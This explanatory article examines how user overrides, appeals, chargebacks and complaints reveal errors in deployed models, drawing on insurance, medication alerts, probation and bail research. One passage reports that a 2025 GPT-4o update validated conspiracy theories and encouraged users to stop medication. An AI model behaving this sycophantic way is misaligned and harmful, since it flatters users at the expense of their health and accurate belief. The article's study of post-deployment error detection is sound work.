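# User overrides, appeals and complaints as evidence of errors in deployed models

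## How a model error becomes a recorded objection

Organizations use machine learning models to flag dangerous prescriptions, refuse insurance claims, take down posts and block card payments. Before release, developers can count a model's errors by running it on cases whose answers they already know. After release, the correct answers are mostly unknown, and the organization learns of errors mainly when someone objects. For example, a doctor ignores a recommendation, a user asks for a deleted post back, a cardholder refuses to pay for something they never bought, or a consumer writes to a regulator. How well the number of recorded objections reflects how often the model is wrong depends on what happens between the error and the entry in a database.

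### Why the correct answer is often missing

Ground truth is the correct answer for a case, used to check a model's output. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on how organizations monitor their models, and 15 of those sources reported trouble getting ground truth. The answer may arrive late, only for some cases, or never. The organization's own response to a prediction may also make the answer impossible to observe.

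Delay is the mildest of these problems. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait for ground truth a "blind period". It lasts days or weeks for card fraud, until customers report charges they didn't make, and can last months or years for clinical predictions.

A lender can see whether the people it accepted repaid their loans, but an applicant it turned down never gets the chance to repay or default, so a wrongful refusal leaves no trace in the repayment data. The model's decisions therefore determine which cases can be used to check it, and this makes the obvious estimate of its accuracy invalid, as *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual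 Outcomes* (2026) examines a version of this problem in cardiac arrest care, where doctors may withdraw life support from a patient with a poor prognosis and nobody can then find out whether that patient would have recovered.

Acting on a correct prediction can also make it look wrong. Say a hospital's model flags a patient as likely to be readmitted, a nurse phones after discharge, and the patient stays well. The prediction now looks like a false alarm. The hospital could evaluate the model only on patients who didn't get a call, but *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) explains that staff often don't choose at random whom to help, so those patients are a skewed sample.

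Organizations fill the gap with indirect signs, such as whether incoming data still resemble older data. Solozobov tested such signs by introducing artificial changes into a set of about 590,000 card transactions. The signs detected the changes that altered the inputs but missed the one that altered only the relation between the inputs and fraud. Another workaround is to generate substitute answers. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' written reports and compares them with an imaging model's output, though the extraction can also go wrong. An objection comes from a person who may know something about the case that the organization's data don't contain, such as that they never bought the shoes.

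### Overrides, appeals, disputes and complaints

An override occurs when the person using a model acts differently from its recommendation. An appeal is a request to review a decision, made by the person it affects or someone acting for them. A dispute is a cardholder's request that the bank reverse a card payment. If the dispute succeeds, the cardholder gets the payment back, usually at the merchant's expense. This returned payment is called a chargeback. A complaint is a report of a problem to a company, a regulator or a public database.

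| Signal | Who objects | To whom | What changes if the objection succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | The person using the model, such as a clinician | Nobody; they just act differently | The action taken in that case, at once |
| Appeal | The affected person or a representative | The organization that decided, or an outside reviewer | The reviewer reverses the decision |
| Dispute | A cardholder | The bank that issued the card | The cardholder gets the money back (a chargeback) |
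| Complaint | Anyone with a problem | A company, regulator or public database | Sometimes a refund or correction, sometimes only a reply |

Unlike an override or an appeal, a complaint doesn't require anyone to review the original decision. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, doesn't resolve complaints itself but passes them on to the bank or lender concerned, which has to respond (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*).

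Unlike appeals and complaints, an override is a direct response to the model's output. A cardholder who disputes a charge probably does not know that a fraud model let it through, and some disputes are about goods that never arrived, which a fraud model could not have predicted. Even when an objection succeeds, the model stays the same until someone retrains or adjusts it.

The rates calculated from these signals have different denominators, which causes a lot of confusion. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by all recommendations or alerts shown. The appeal rate is the number of appeals divided by all decisions that people could have appealed, while the overturn rate is the number of reversed decisions divided by appeals decided. With an appeal rate of 1% and an overturn rate of 80%, for example, reviewers have reversed fewer than 1% of the decisions that people could have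 appealed.

### From error to record

Public health officials have long had a similar counting problem. A case of food poisoning enters US laboratory statistics only if the ill person seeks care, someone submits a specimen, the laboratory identifies the germ, and the result reaches the authorities. *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* estimates the true number of illnesses by multiplying the recorded cases by a separate factor for each reason that cases go unrecorded.

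The losses can be large. In *Nontyphoidal Salmonella Infection, Guangdong Province, China, 2012*, 38.6% of people with diarrhea in a household survey had sought medical care. Hospitals in the study took samples from 45.3% of their diarrhea cases and tested 29.9% of the samples. Multiplying these rates gives about 5 tests for every 100 illnesses, counting both positive and negative results.

A model error has to survive a similar chain. Take a health insurer whose model wrongly denies a claim.

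The error first has to affect someone, and a clerk might catch it before the letter goes out. The patient then has to notice the effect, which won't happen if the letter stays unopened. Next they have to suspect an error, which is hard to judge alone, and many people will assume the insurer applied its rules correctly. Dai and colleagues cite earlier research in which participants were unsure whether an algorithm's behavior counted as harmful, especially when they didn't know what had happened to others.

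A patient who suspects an error needs to know that they can object, and how. Microsoft's design guidance *Encourage explicit feedback on individual system outputs* lists among common pitfalls that users can't tell that feedback is possible, or how to give it. The patient also has to think objecting is worth the effort, which depends on how much money is at stake and whether they expect anyone to listen. Then they have to file the objection, and some people who mean to will miss the deadline or abandon the form. Finally, the insurer has to record the objection, but a call-center agent may settle the matter by phone and log nothing. The State of Oregon's *User feedback mechanism* (2026), part of its policy on responsible AI use, addresses this last step. It says that before an AI tool stays in use, its owner should be able to say that if someone flags an output as wrong, "a human will actually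 see it".

Here is the chain with invented numbers, starting from 1,000 wrongful denials. Each share applies to the people left after the step before.

| Step | Share who get through | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The denial affects a patient | 80% | 800 |
| The patient notices it | 75% | 600 |
| The patient suspects an error | 50% | 300 |
| The patient knows of a channel | two thirds | 200 |
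| The patient judges the effort worthwhile | 50% | 100 |
| The patient files | 80% | 80 |
| The insurer records the objection | 75% | 60 |

Only 6% of the errors end up on record, even though no step loses more than half of the people who reach it. Because the total depends on the product of the rates at each step, it is also sensitive to factors unrelated to the model. If the insurer printed appeal instructions on every letter, so that everyone who suspected an error knew how to appeal, recorded objections would rise from 60 to 90 with no change in the model's accuracy.

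The steps from error to recorded objection differ for other signals, such as clinicians' overrides. A clinician sees the recommendation on screen and the software can log an override automatically, so many of the unrecorded errors are probably ones the clinician never suspected. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, makes clinicians less likely to suspect an error. The share of errors lost at each step also differs between groups of people. Someone who gains from an error, such as an overpayment, has little reason to report it.

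The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* in 2023 and is now revising it. Measure 3.3 of the framework calls for processes through which users and affected communities can report problems and appeal outcomes, and for organizations to integrate these into their evaluation metrics. On its *Measure* page, NIST suggests actions that include analyzing the rate and results of appeals and measuring whether people know they can give feedback.

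### What an objection rate contains

Some people object to outputs that were correct. An objection of this kind is a false report, whether it takes the form of an override, an appeal, a dispute or a complaint. Let e be the model's error rate, s the chance that an error draws a recorded objection, and f the chance that a correct output does. Out of N outputs, e·N are wrong and bring in e·s·N objections. The other (1−e)·N are correct and bring in (1−e)·f·N. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

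**objection rate = e·s + (1−e)·f**

This assumes at most one objection per output, and s and f are averages over cases that may differ a great deal.

Suppose the insurer's model denies 100,000 claims, 10% of them wrongly. If s = 6%, as in the table, and 1% of people with a correct denial object anyway, the 10,000 wrongful denials produce 600 objections and the 90,000 correct ones produce 900. The insurer sees 1,500 objections, a rate of 1.5%, when the true error rate is 10%. Most of those objections are false reports because correct denials outnumber wrongful ones nine to one, even though a patient with a wrongful denial is six times as likely to object.

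The insurer can't run this calculation backwards, because it has one equation and three unknowns. All of the following give 1,500 objections per 100,000 denials:

| Error rate (e) | Errors that draw an objection (s) | Correct denials that draw one (f) | Objections to errors | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | any value | 1.5% | 0 | 1,500 |
| 2% | 26% | 1% | 520 | 980 |
| 10% | 6% | 1% | 600 | 900 |
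| 30% | 5% | 0% | 1,500 | 0 |

The objection rate alone cannot rule out any error rate. If patients object to 1.5% of correct denials and 1.5% of incorrect ones, the overall objection rate is 1.5% at any error rate from 0 to 100%.

Tracking the objection rate over time doesn't solve this problem. If the objection rate rises from 1.5% to 2%, the error rate may have doubled to 20% with s and f unchanged, or the error rate may have stayed at 10% while s rose from 6% to 11%, perhaps because a news story told patients how to appeal. The insurer would want to respond very differently in the two cases, but it can't tell them apart from the objection rate alone.

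Information from outside the rate helps. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) addresses the same difficulty in residents' reports of problems to their city, where a quiet neighborhood may have few problems or few people who report them. It uses duplicate reports about the same incident to separate how often incidents occur from how often residents report them. This method is harder to apply to insurance denials, because usually only one person is in a position to object to each denial.

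An objection is a claim that something went wrong, and it takes a review to confirm the error. Even a successful appeal doesn't necessarily show that the model was wrong, because the patient may have sent in a document that the model never had, or persuaded the reviewer to make an exception to a rule that the model applied correctly. Dai and colleagues also note that one person's bad experience doesn't by itself imply a problem with the system, though many similar reports might.

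Their main example is a case where reports did accumulate. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's model, and users began posting that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI hadn't identified the problem beforehand. It withdrew the update about a week later, and didn't need to know the error rate to do so. Objections can be very good evidence that a type of error exists and still give almost no information about how common it is.

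### What silence means

In the insurance example, 98,500 denials draw no recorded objection, and 9,400 of those (9.5%) are wrong, compared with 10% of all denials. So learning that a patient didn't object should barely change an estimate of whether the denial was correct.

Of every 1,000 errors, 940 leave no record. Of these, 700 never affected a patient, went unnoticed or raised no suspicion. People suspected another 220 but didn't file an objection. Some didn't know where to file, and others decided that fighting the denial wasn't worth the trouble. For the last 20, people did object, but the insurer failed to record it. To the insurer, all 940 look the same as a correct denial that the patient accepted.

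Fraud teams often have to count a card payment as genuine if nobody reports it. Solozobov describes a common assumption that a transaction's true status is known once customers have had several days to react. Under this assumption, a fraudulent charge too small for the cardholder to notice is recorded as a correct approval.

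## Clinician overrides of alerts and recommendations

Because systems log overrides automatically, researchers have been able to study very large numbers of them, mostly for medication alerts. These alerts warn clinicians about problems with a drug order, such as a patient's allergy to the drug or a harmful interaction with another drug. They come from clinical decision support systems, most of which apply hand-written rules to the patient's record, so the evidence is mainly about rules rather than models trained on data.

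### From alert to log entry

*Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) describes an alert rule for digoxin at Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group. Digoxin is a heart drug that is more dangerous when a patient's potassium is low. If a patient on digoxin has a potassium level below 3.0, or has had no potassium test in 90 days, the software shows an alert suggesting a potassium supplement and a repeat test. The clinician can follow the suggestion or override it. The software may then prompt for a reason, from a menu or in free text, and it logs the alert, the response and any reason.

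Researchers differ on which responses count as overrides. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease appeared 1,243 times. Clinicians overrode it 59.6% of the time and chose "remind me next visit" another 14.6%, so counting postponements as overrides would raise the rate to 74%. The most common reason for an override was that the clinician would repeat the blood pressure measurement, which is not really a rejection of the alert. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* groups acknowledging, postponing and dismissing an alert together as failures to respond.

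Override counts also depend on how long responses are tracked after an alert. Park and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, count an override when a physician drops an order after an alert but enters the same prescription again within 48 hours. At Vanderbilt University Hospital, clinicians at first overrode 82% of a set of alerts about drugs for patients with kidney injury, but within 24 hours they had changed or stopped 47% of the drugs concerned, according to HealthExec's *High alert overrides, low adherence hinder CDS success*. A log that ends at the first response would omit those changes, though some of them may have been unrelated to the alerts.

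### Alert fatigue

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts, with average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, where people who see too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones, start dismissing them without considering each one. Clinicians in one setting received an average of 56 alerts a day and spent 49 minutes a day on them, which is less than a minute each.

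A high override rate doesn't establish alert fatigue, because clinicians who read every alert carefully would also override most of them if most were useless. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched 22 systematic reviews for a working definition of alert fatigue and found one, which used the number of alerts as a proxy for it. Twelve of the reviews reported the number of alerts and ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate, which you need to know to tell fatigue from good judgment.

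Ray and colleagues reason that fatigued clinicians would dismiss every type of alert at about the same rate, because they have stopped telling the types apart. In the outpatient data they discuss, override rates differed a lot by type. That looks more like selective judgment, good or bad, than fatigue, and it calls for a different remedy. For example, if clinicians underestimate the danger of drug interactions, making the severity of each interaction alert clearer may help more than showing fewer of them. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall from an earlier baseline in the share of alerts that clinicians respond to appropriately, after accounting for other causes. They present this as a hypothesis that needs testing.

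Real changes in alert volume rarely show whether fatigue causes overrides, because other things change at the same time. Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, compared a hospital's old in-house software with the commercial system that replaced it, and found much higher rates of both alerts and overrides under the new one. Fatigue would produce this result, but the switch also made the alerts less relevant, by removing the hospital's own tailoring, and later, by moving them to the moment when the clinician signs the order.

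### Why the recorded reason may not be the real one

Busy clinicians often pick whatever closes an alert fastest. Alsaidan and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined about 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians selected no reason for 37.7% of them. For another 43.3%, they chose "physician approved override", which gives no information beyond the override itself. Clinicians entered free text 13,461 times, and 68% of those entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

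Even a reason that sounds informative can mislead. In *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides*, Rehr and colleagues (2018) studied the intensive care units of a large teaching hospital. Clinicians there could override an alert without giving a reason or choose one of six reasons from a menu, but they couldn't add a comment if they used the menu. One option was "Inaccurate warning", which seems to identify faulty alerts. Over five months, clinicians chose it for 268 of 26,501 overrides (1.0%), and only 22 of the 493 clinicians who overrode alerts used it.

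Reviewers checked 93 of those cases, covering alerts about doses, allergies and drug interactions.

| Type of alert | "Inaccurate warning" overrides reviewed | Judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 48 | 40 (83%) |
| Dose | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Drug interaction | 15 | 0 |
| All three | 93 | 61 (66%) |

The warning was accurate in all 15 interaction cases. Rehr and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have discounted the risk because intensive care patients are closely monitored. If so, they could have chosen a better option from the menu, "Will monitor". The reviewers were also strict, counting an interaction as a real risk no matter how rare the harm.

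Some of the justified complaints exposed obvious faults. In one case, a seafood allergy recorded as an iodine allergy set off an alert for the heart drug amiodarone. In others, the software treated the saline a drug came in as the allergen. Staff corrected only one of the 48 allergy entries behind these alerts during the patient's stay in intensive care, so the other 47 could keep triggering the same alerts for the next clinician.

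### How often reviewers side with the clinician

To find out whether overrides are right, researchers usually have pharmacists or physicians check a sample of them against patients' charts, using criteria set in advance. The results vary considerably across three large datasets.

In the outpatient data, clinicians overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts. Reviewers examined 600 of the overrides and judged an average of 53% appropriate. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and Slight, 2018) covered three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital, where clinicians overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. About 60% of those overrides were appropriate. (Poly and colleagues list an override rate of 46.2% for the same study, across six types of alert instead of three.) In six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in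 Boston, clinicians overrode 88.5% of alerts between July 2016 and April 2017, and reviewers judged 81.6% of 2,448 selected overrides appropriate.

The averages hide large differences between types of alert. This table gives the percentage of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate:

| Type of alert | Outpatients | Inpatients | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 92% | 96.5% | 83.4% |
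| Drug interaction | 12% | 62% | 82% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% | not studied |
| Kidney function | 12% | 2.2% | 87.5% |
| Patient's age | 39% | 26.4% | 14.3% |

Most overrides of allergy alerts were appropriate in every setting, but the share of kidney alert overrides that were appropriate ranged from 2.2% among inpatients to 87.5% in intensive care. The intensive care units used a commercial set of rules. About half of their overridden kidney alerts concerned electrolytes such as potassium, and the reviewers considered these alerts clinically insignificant. The hospital's previous software hadn't shown them. Because the rules behind "kidney alerts" can differ so much between hospitals, one hospital can't assume that another's results apply to it.

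Age alerts in intensive care are unusual because clinicians overrode only 2.3% of them, yet reviewers disagreed with most of the few overrides they examined. A low override rate may mean that clinicians find the alerts useful, but the remaining overrides may still be wrong.

An appropriate override also doesn't imply that the alert was wrong. A clinician may reasonably continue a drug that the patient has tolerated before, or accept a risk to keep a dying patient comfortable. At one institution, clinicians overrode all of the roughly 42,000 kidney-related alerts in a year. Among alerts recommending a different dose, reviewers judged 12.5% of the alerts and 90.5% of the overrides appropriate. Those shares add up to 103%, so the alert and the override must both have been appropriate in at least 3% of cases.

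The reviewers' verdicts also have limits. Poly and colleagues report high agreement between reviewers, with kappa values between 0.79 and 0.97 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The reviewers therefore applied their criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be wrong. In many of the studies, reviewers also considered the clinician's stated reason, and accepted reasons such as "will monitor as recommended" if the guidelines supported monitoring. If the clinician picked that reason only to close the alert, the verdict may be too generous.

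Some evidence suggests that the verdicts track real harm. In the Brigham study, reviewers who didn't know the earlier verdicts looked for injuries from the drugs concerned. They found 56 adverse drug events but classed 52 as only possibly due to the drug. The rate was 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one. The study was observational, so other differences between the patients could explain part of the gap. The two rates also imply that about three quarters of the events followed appropriate overrides, because these were far more common.

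### Separating wrong alerts from wrong responses

Reviewing only overrides leaves out the alerts that clinicians accepted, some of which were wrong. The informatics researcher Allison McCoy developed a framework that covers both overridden and accepted alerts. For each alert, reviewers judge separately whether it should have appeared and whether the clinician's response was right.

McCoy (2010), in *Achieving Medication Safety During Acute Kidney Injury*, had kidney specialists review 487 alerts at Vanderbilt. They judged 96 alerts and 82 responses inappropriate, with 8 cases in both groups. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

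| | Response appropriate | Response inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert appropriate** | Success: 317 | Non-adherence: 74 |
| **Alert inappropriate** | Justifiable override: 88 | Unintended adverse consequence: 8 |

Non-adherence here means that the clinician failed to act on a good alert, and an unintended adverse consequence means that a bad alert led to a bad decision. A review of overrides alone would miss the second kind of error, because the clinician followed the alert.

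Clinicians initially overrode 82% of these alerts, but only 20% of the alerts were inappropriate. Treating the override rate as the alerts' error rate would have overestimated the error rate fourfold, which is one reason the override rate makes a poor target. McCoy's dissertation gives a lower initial override rate, 67%, for the same number of alerts. The 82% figure comes from HealthExec's report on the later journal article, and the dissertation and the article presumably count different responses as overrides.

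The specialists gave the same verdict on 85% of alerts and 78% of responses, but the kappa values, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.46 and 0.37. McCoy attributes the disagreement partly to the lack of an agreed standard for dosing these drugs in patients whose kidney function is changing. Some reviewers were willing to wait for another blood test where others wanted immediate action. The charts also often left out why the clinician had chosen the drug. Expert review is about the best substitute for ground truth that hospitals have here, but it is fairly noisy, and too slow to repeat easily for every rule.

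### Finding broken rules from angry comments

The clearest case of overrides revealing faults began by accident, when a student researcher at Partners HealthCare was reading free-text override reasons and noticed that some clinicians sounded furious. Aaron and colleagues then checked whether the clinicians' complaints were justified.

During the study period, from May 2015 to March 2017, 282 rules triggered at least one alert. The researchers took the 120 rules with ten or more comments and sampled up to 50 comments for each. One reviewer compared the comments with the patients' charts and the rule's logic, and a second reviewer checked the findings. They classified a rule as broken if at least one alert had appeared contrary to the rule's stated logic. They found 62 broken rules and another 13 that worked as written but ignored something important in the chart. Together, these 75 faulty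 rules made up 27% of the 282.

The digoxin rule was one of the broken ones. Clinicians complained that it fired for patients with normal potassium. These alerts went off when the laboratory entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (meaning the blood sample was damaged) where the software expected a number. After the hospital fixed the rule, alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.

Another rule recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients who were already taking one. One clinician wrote "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and another wrote "you are stupid". The software had filed carvedilol under a different drug class, so the rule didn't count it as a beta blocker. A third rule called for blood tests for patients on the immune-suppressing drug cyclosporine, including those who used it only as eye drops and didn't need the tests.

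Aaron and colleagues also tested whether software could pick out the faulty rules. They ranked the 120 rules in three ways and counted how many of the top 20 were faulty. A random order would give about 12.

| Ranked by | Faulty rules in the top 20 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that drew a comment | 8 | 0.487 |
| Share of comments with words or punctuation suggesting frustration | 16 | 0.723 |
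| Share of comments that a trained text classifier flagged | 17 | 0.738 |

AUC is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen faulty rule above a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The content of clinicians' comments was quite informative for finding faults, but how often they commented was useless. The word list did almost as well as the classifier and took much less work. Because comments were short, the hospital group decided that staff could read all of them. It now emails each day's comments to the team that maintains the rules, with the cranky ones highlighted.

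The comments often show where a fault is, but not how many of a rule's alerts were wrong, since a single bad alert was enough to call the rule broken. There may be more faulty rules than the study counted, because the researchers didn't investigate rules with few comments.

A rule that fails to fire produces no alert, so clinicians have nothing to override or complain about. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found such failures particularly difficult to detect. They can start when someone changes a drug code, upgrades the software or switches off a rule by mistake. Overrides can reveal false alarms, but a hospital needs other methods to find missed warnings, such as watching for a sudden drop in how often a rule fires.

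Sometimes an alert's content is fine, but it reaches the wrong person or arrives at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that asks physicians to verify a new patient's home medications. It fires if they open that part of the record before the pharmacist has finished with it. Physicians who override this alert are objecting to the workflow, so it would be a mistake to count the override as evidence that the software was wrong about the patient.

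### Where machine learning models differ

At least three of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined concern predictive models. One covers machine learning for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, another covers AI that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate, and a third covers models built into health records. All three reported how often clinicians accepted or overrode the alerts, but not whether the overrides were appropriate.

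As with rules, clinicians using these models will probably be short of time and pick convenient reasons from a menu. But an override is harder to interpret when the output is a prediction. A clinician can refute the digoxin alert by pointing to a potassium level of 4.3. A sepsis model might estimate a 20% risk. If the clinician overrides that alert and the patient turns out not to have sepsis, the model hasn't necessarily made an error, because four out of five patients with that score won't have sepsis if the estimate is right. Checking the estimate requires outcomes for many patients with similar scores, including those whose alerts clinicians accepted. Early antibiotics can also make a correct prediction look wrong by preventing sepsis, as the nurse's phone call did for readmissions.

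Comments are also less likely to lead to a repair when the alert comes from a trained model. The hospital could add the missing drug class to the beta blocker rule once someone noticed that it didn't recognize carvedilol. A trained model usually has no single line to correct, and retraining it on clinicians' overrides has its own problems. A comment could still expose a fault in the model's input data, such as a word in a field meant for numbers.

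For some tools, it isn't obvious what the software should log as an override. A radiologist who disagrees with an image-reading model may write a different report without clicking anything, so the hospital has to compare the report with the model's output to discover the override. When a language model drafts a treatment plan, the clinician might keep the drug, halve the dose and delete the follow-up test. Someone has to decide whether that counts as one override, two or none before the hospital can calculate an override rate.

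## Whether overrides correct model errors: evidence from outcomes

Expert reviewers judge an override by what the clinician could have known at the time. Researchers can also judge an override by what happened afterward. If a parole officer treats someone as more dangerous than a risk score suggests, arrest records will eventually show whether the police arrested that person again. Much of this research comes from criminal justice, where courts and police already keep such records. Most of the tools there are simple points-based scores, but the same test works for more complex models.

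### Why outcomes are hard to interpret

Suppose a score gives each of 100 parolees a 20% chance of rearrest under standard supervision. Their officer thinks that's too low and moves all 100 to strict supervision. Strict supervision may itself change how many are rearrested, just as the nurse's phone call may change how many at-risk patients are readmitted. Nobody sees how many parolees would have been rearrested under standard supervision.

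It helps to separate two questions. Did the officer predict better than the score, and did the officer's action produce a better result? With invented numbers, there are four possibilities:

| Rearrests if left on standard supervision (never seen) | Rearrests under strict supervision | Was the officer right that the score was too low? | Did the move prevent rearrests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | No | No |
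| 40 | 20 | Yes | Yes, 20 |
| 20 | 13 | No | Yes, 7 |
| 40 | 40 | Yes | No |

Only the rearrests in the second column are recorded. That column shows 20 rearrests in each of the first two rows, as the score predicted, although the officer was wrong in one row and right in the other. In the third row, the officer misjudged the risk but still prevented seven rearrests.

### Probation and parole officers

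US federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to score the people they supervise on 15 risk factors, including criminal history and employment. The tool sorts people into four risk levels, from low to high, and officers can change someone's level if a supervisor approves. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied 259,571 people first assessed between 2012 and 2017 and checked for rearrests over the next two years. Officers overrode the level for 10.6% of these people, raising it in about 99% of those cases.

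To test the officers' predictions, Cohen and colleagues compared how well the original and adjusted levels ranked the 27,480 people with overrides by risk of rearrest. The AUC was 0.67 for the original levels and 0.56 for the adjusted ones. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Much of that fall comes from sex offenders. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten) reports that policy recommended putting them at the highest level at first, while the officer reviewed the case. Officers moved 93% of the people with this type of override to the top level. With almost everyone at the same level, there was little left to rank, so an AUC of 0.51 isn't surprising. The 13,228 discretionary overrides, which officers had to justify in writing, are a fairer test of their judgment. For these, the AUC fell modestly, from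 0.67 to 0.63, although overrides were meant to improve on the score.

The officers' written justifications may explain why the overrides didn't correct errors. Officers most often cited substance abuse, and more than half of their reasons concerned things the score already measures, which Cohen and colleagues call double-counting. Other reasons, such as electronic location monitoring, were about workload, so officers who gave them may not have disagreed with the score.

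Among the people whom officers moved to the highest level, 16.9% had a new arrest, which is low for a supposedly high-risk group. Officers may have overestimated the risk, or close supervision may have reduced it. Cohen and colleagues respond to the second possibility by pointing out that the rearrest rate for everyone with an override was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels, so the overrides only "re-shuffled" the same cases. But the two rates have to match, because they count the same people and the same arrests, so they can't show how many arrests there would have been without the overrides.

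A matched comparison found that the odds of rearrest were about 60% lower for people with overrides than for similar people without them. But the analysis held the final supervision level fixed, so in effect it compared people whom officers had moved up to a level with people whose scores had put them there. The first group had lower scores and should have fewer arrests even if supervision has no effect, so the comparison also leaves open whether overrides correct model errors.

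Most of the earlier studies that Cohen and colleagues review found the same decline in predictive accuracy. In one Canadian study, officers lowered 144 risk levels and raised only 93, so the decline isn't limited to places where nearly all overrides raise the risk level. In a study of about 11,000 young people in Ohio, the decline wasn't statistically significant.

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examines the results of parole officers' decisions in Georgia, where a risk score from 1 to 10 determines whether the state recommends standard, high or specialized supervision. To compare similar people, it uses 8,352 parolees released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were right next to a cutoff between levels. Officers chose a stricter level than recommended for 1,254 of them and a more lenient one for 941.

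About 61% of the whole group had a new arrest within three years. After stricter overrides, the rate was 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower than when officers followed the recommendation, depending on which other factors the analysis adjusted for. After lenient overrides, the rate was not significantly different from when officers followed the recommendation, which suggests these overrides saved officers' time with little increase in new arrests.

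Assamidanov and Powell conclude that the stricter supervision reduced reoffending. They say officers were randomly matched to parolees, but each officer chose whom to override, so the groups' reoffending rates could differ for other reasons. They argue that these choices would hide some of the benefit, because officers were stricter with people who had violent records. However, the people supervised more strictly were also slightly older and had fewer past arrests for felonies, property crimes and drug crimes, which would tend to lower their rearrest rate. Adjusting for criminal history reduced the estimate from 8.0 to 6.0 points. The real effect may therefore be smaller than the headline numbers.

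Even if the Georgia result is correct, it is compatible with the federal one. Officers who can't predict better than the score can still reduce reoffending if strict supervision helps most of the people who receive it, as in the third row of the table. In that case, the supervision causes the reduction, rather than the officers' judgment about who needs it. To show that their judgment contributed, a study would have to find that the people they picked benefited more than randomly chosen parolees with the same scores would have.

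The Georgia result also weakens the federal one a little. If supervision works, and people at the highest levels get the most of it, officers' predictions will look less accurate in the arrest records than they were.

### Judges setting bail

Bail judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant based on the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

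Detention nearly always prevents misconduct, whether or not the defendant would have committed any, so the interesting question is how well judges predict misconduct. Their decisions can be assessed as predictions because judges in this city may consider only the risk of misconduct. A lenient judge will usually see more misconduct than a strict one, even if both are equally good at judging which defendants are riskier. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

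Some of those defendants were in jail, so Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. The court assigns cases to judges more or less at random within a shift, so judges see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, so the misconduct rate among their defendants is close to the rate for the whole group. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate, fitted a line, and extended it to the point where a judge would release everyone. They repeated this for a range of score cutoffs.

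Without that step, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Those limits come from assuming that none, or all, of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released.

An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. At the judges' existing release rates, overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, though this figure is less certain (standard error 14 points). The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm weren't just lucky, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too.

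The good judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so a court couldn't have identified them from the number of overrides alone. An override by one of the good judges is decent evidence that the algorithm was wrong about the defendant's risk, while overrides by most of the others are weak evidence or none.

### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

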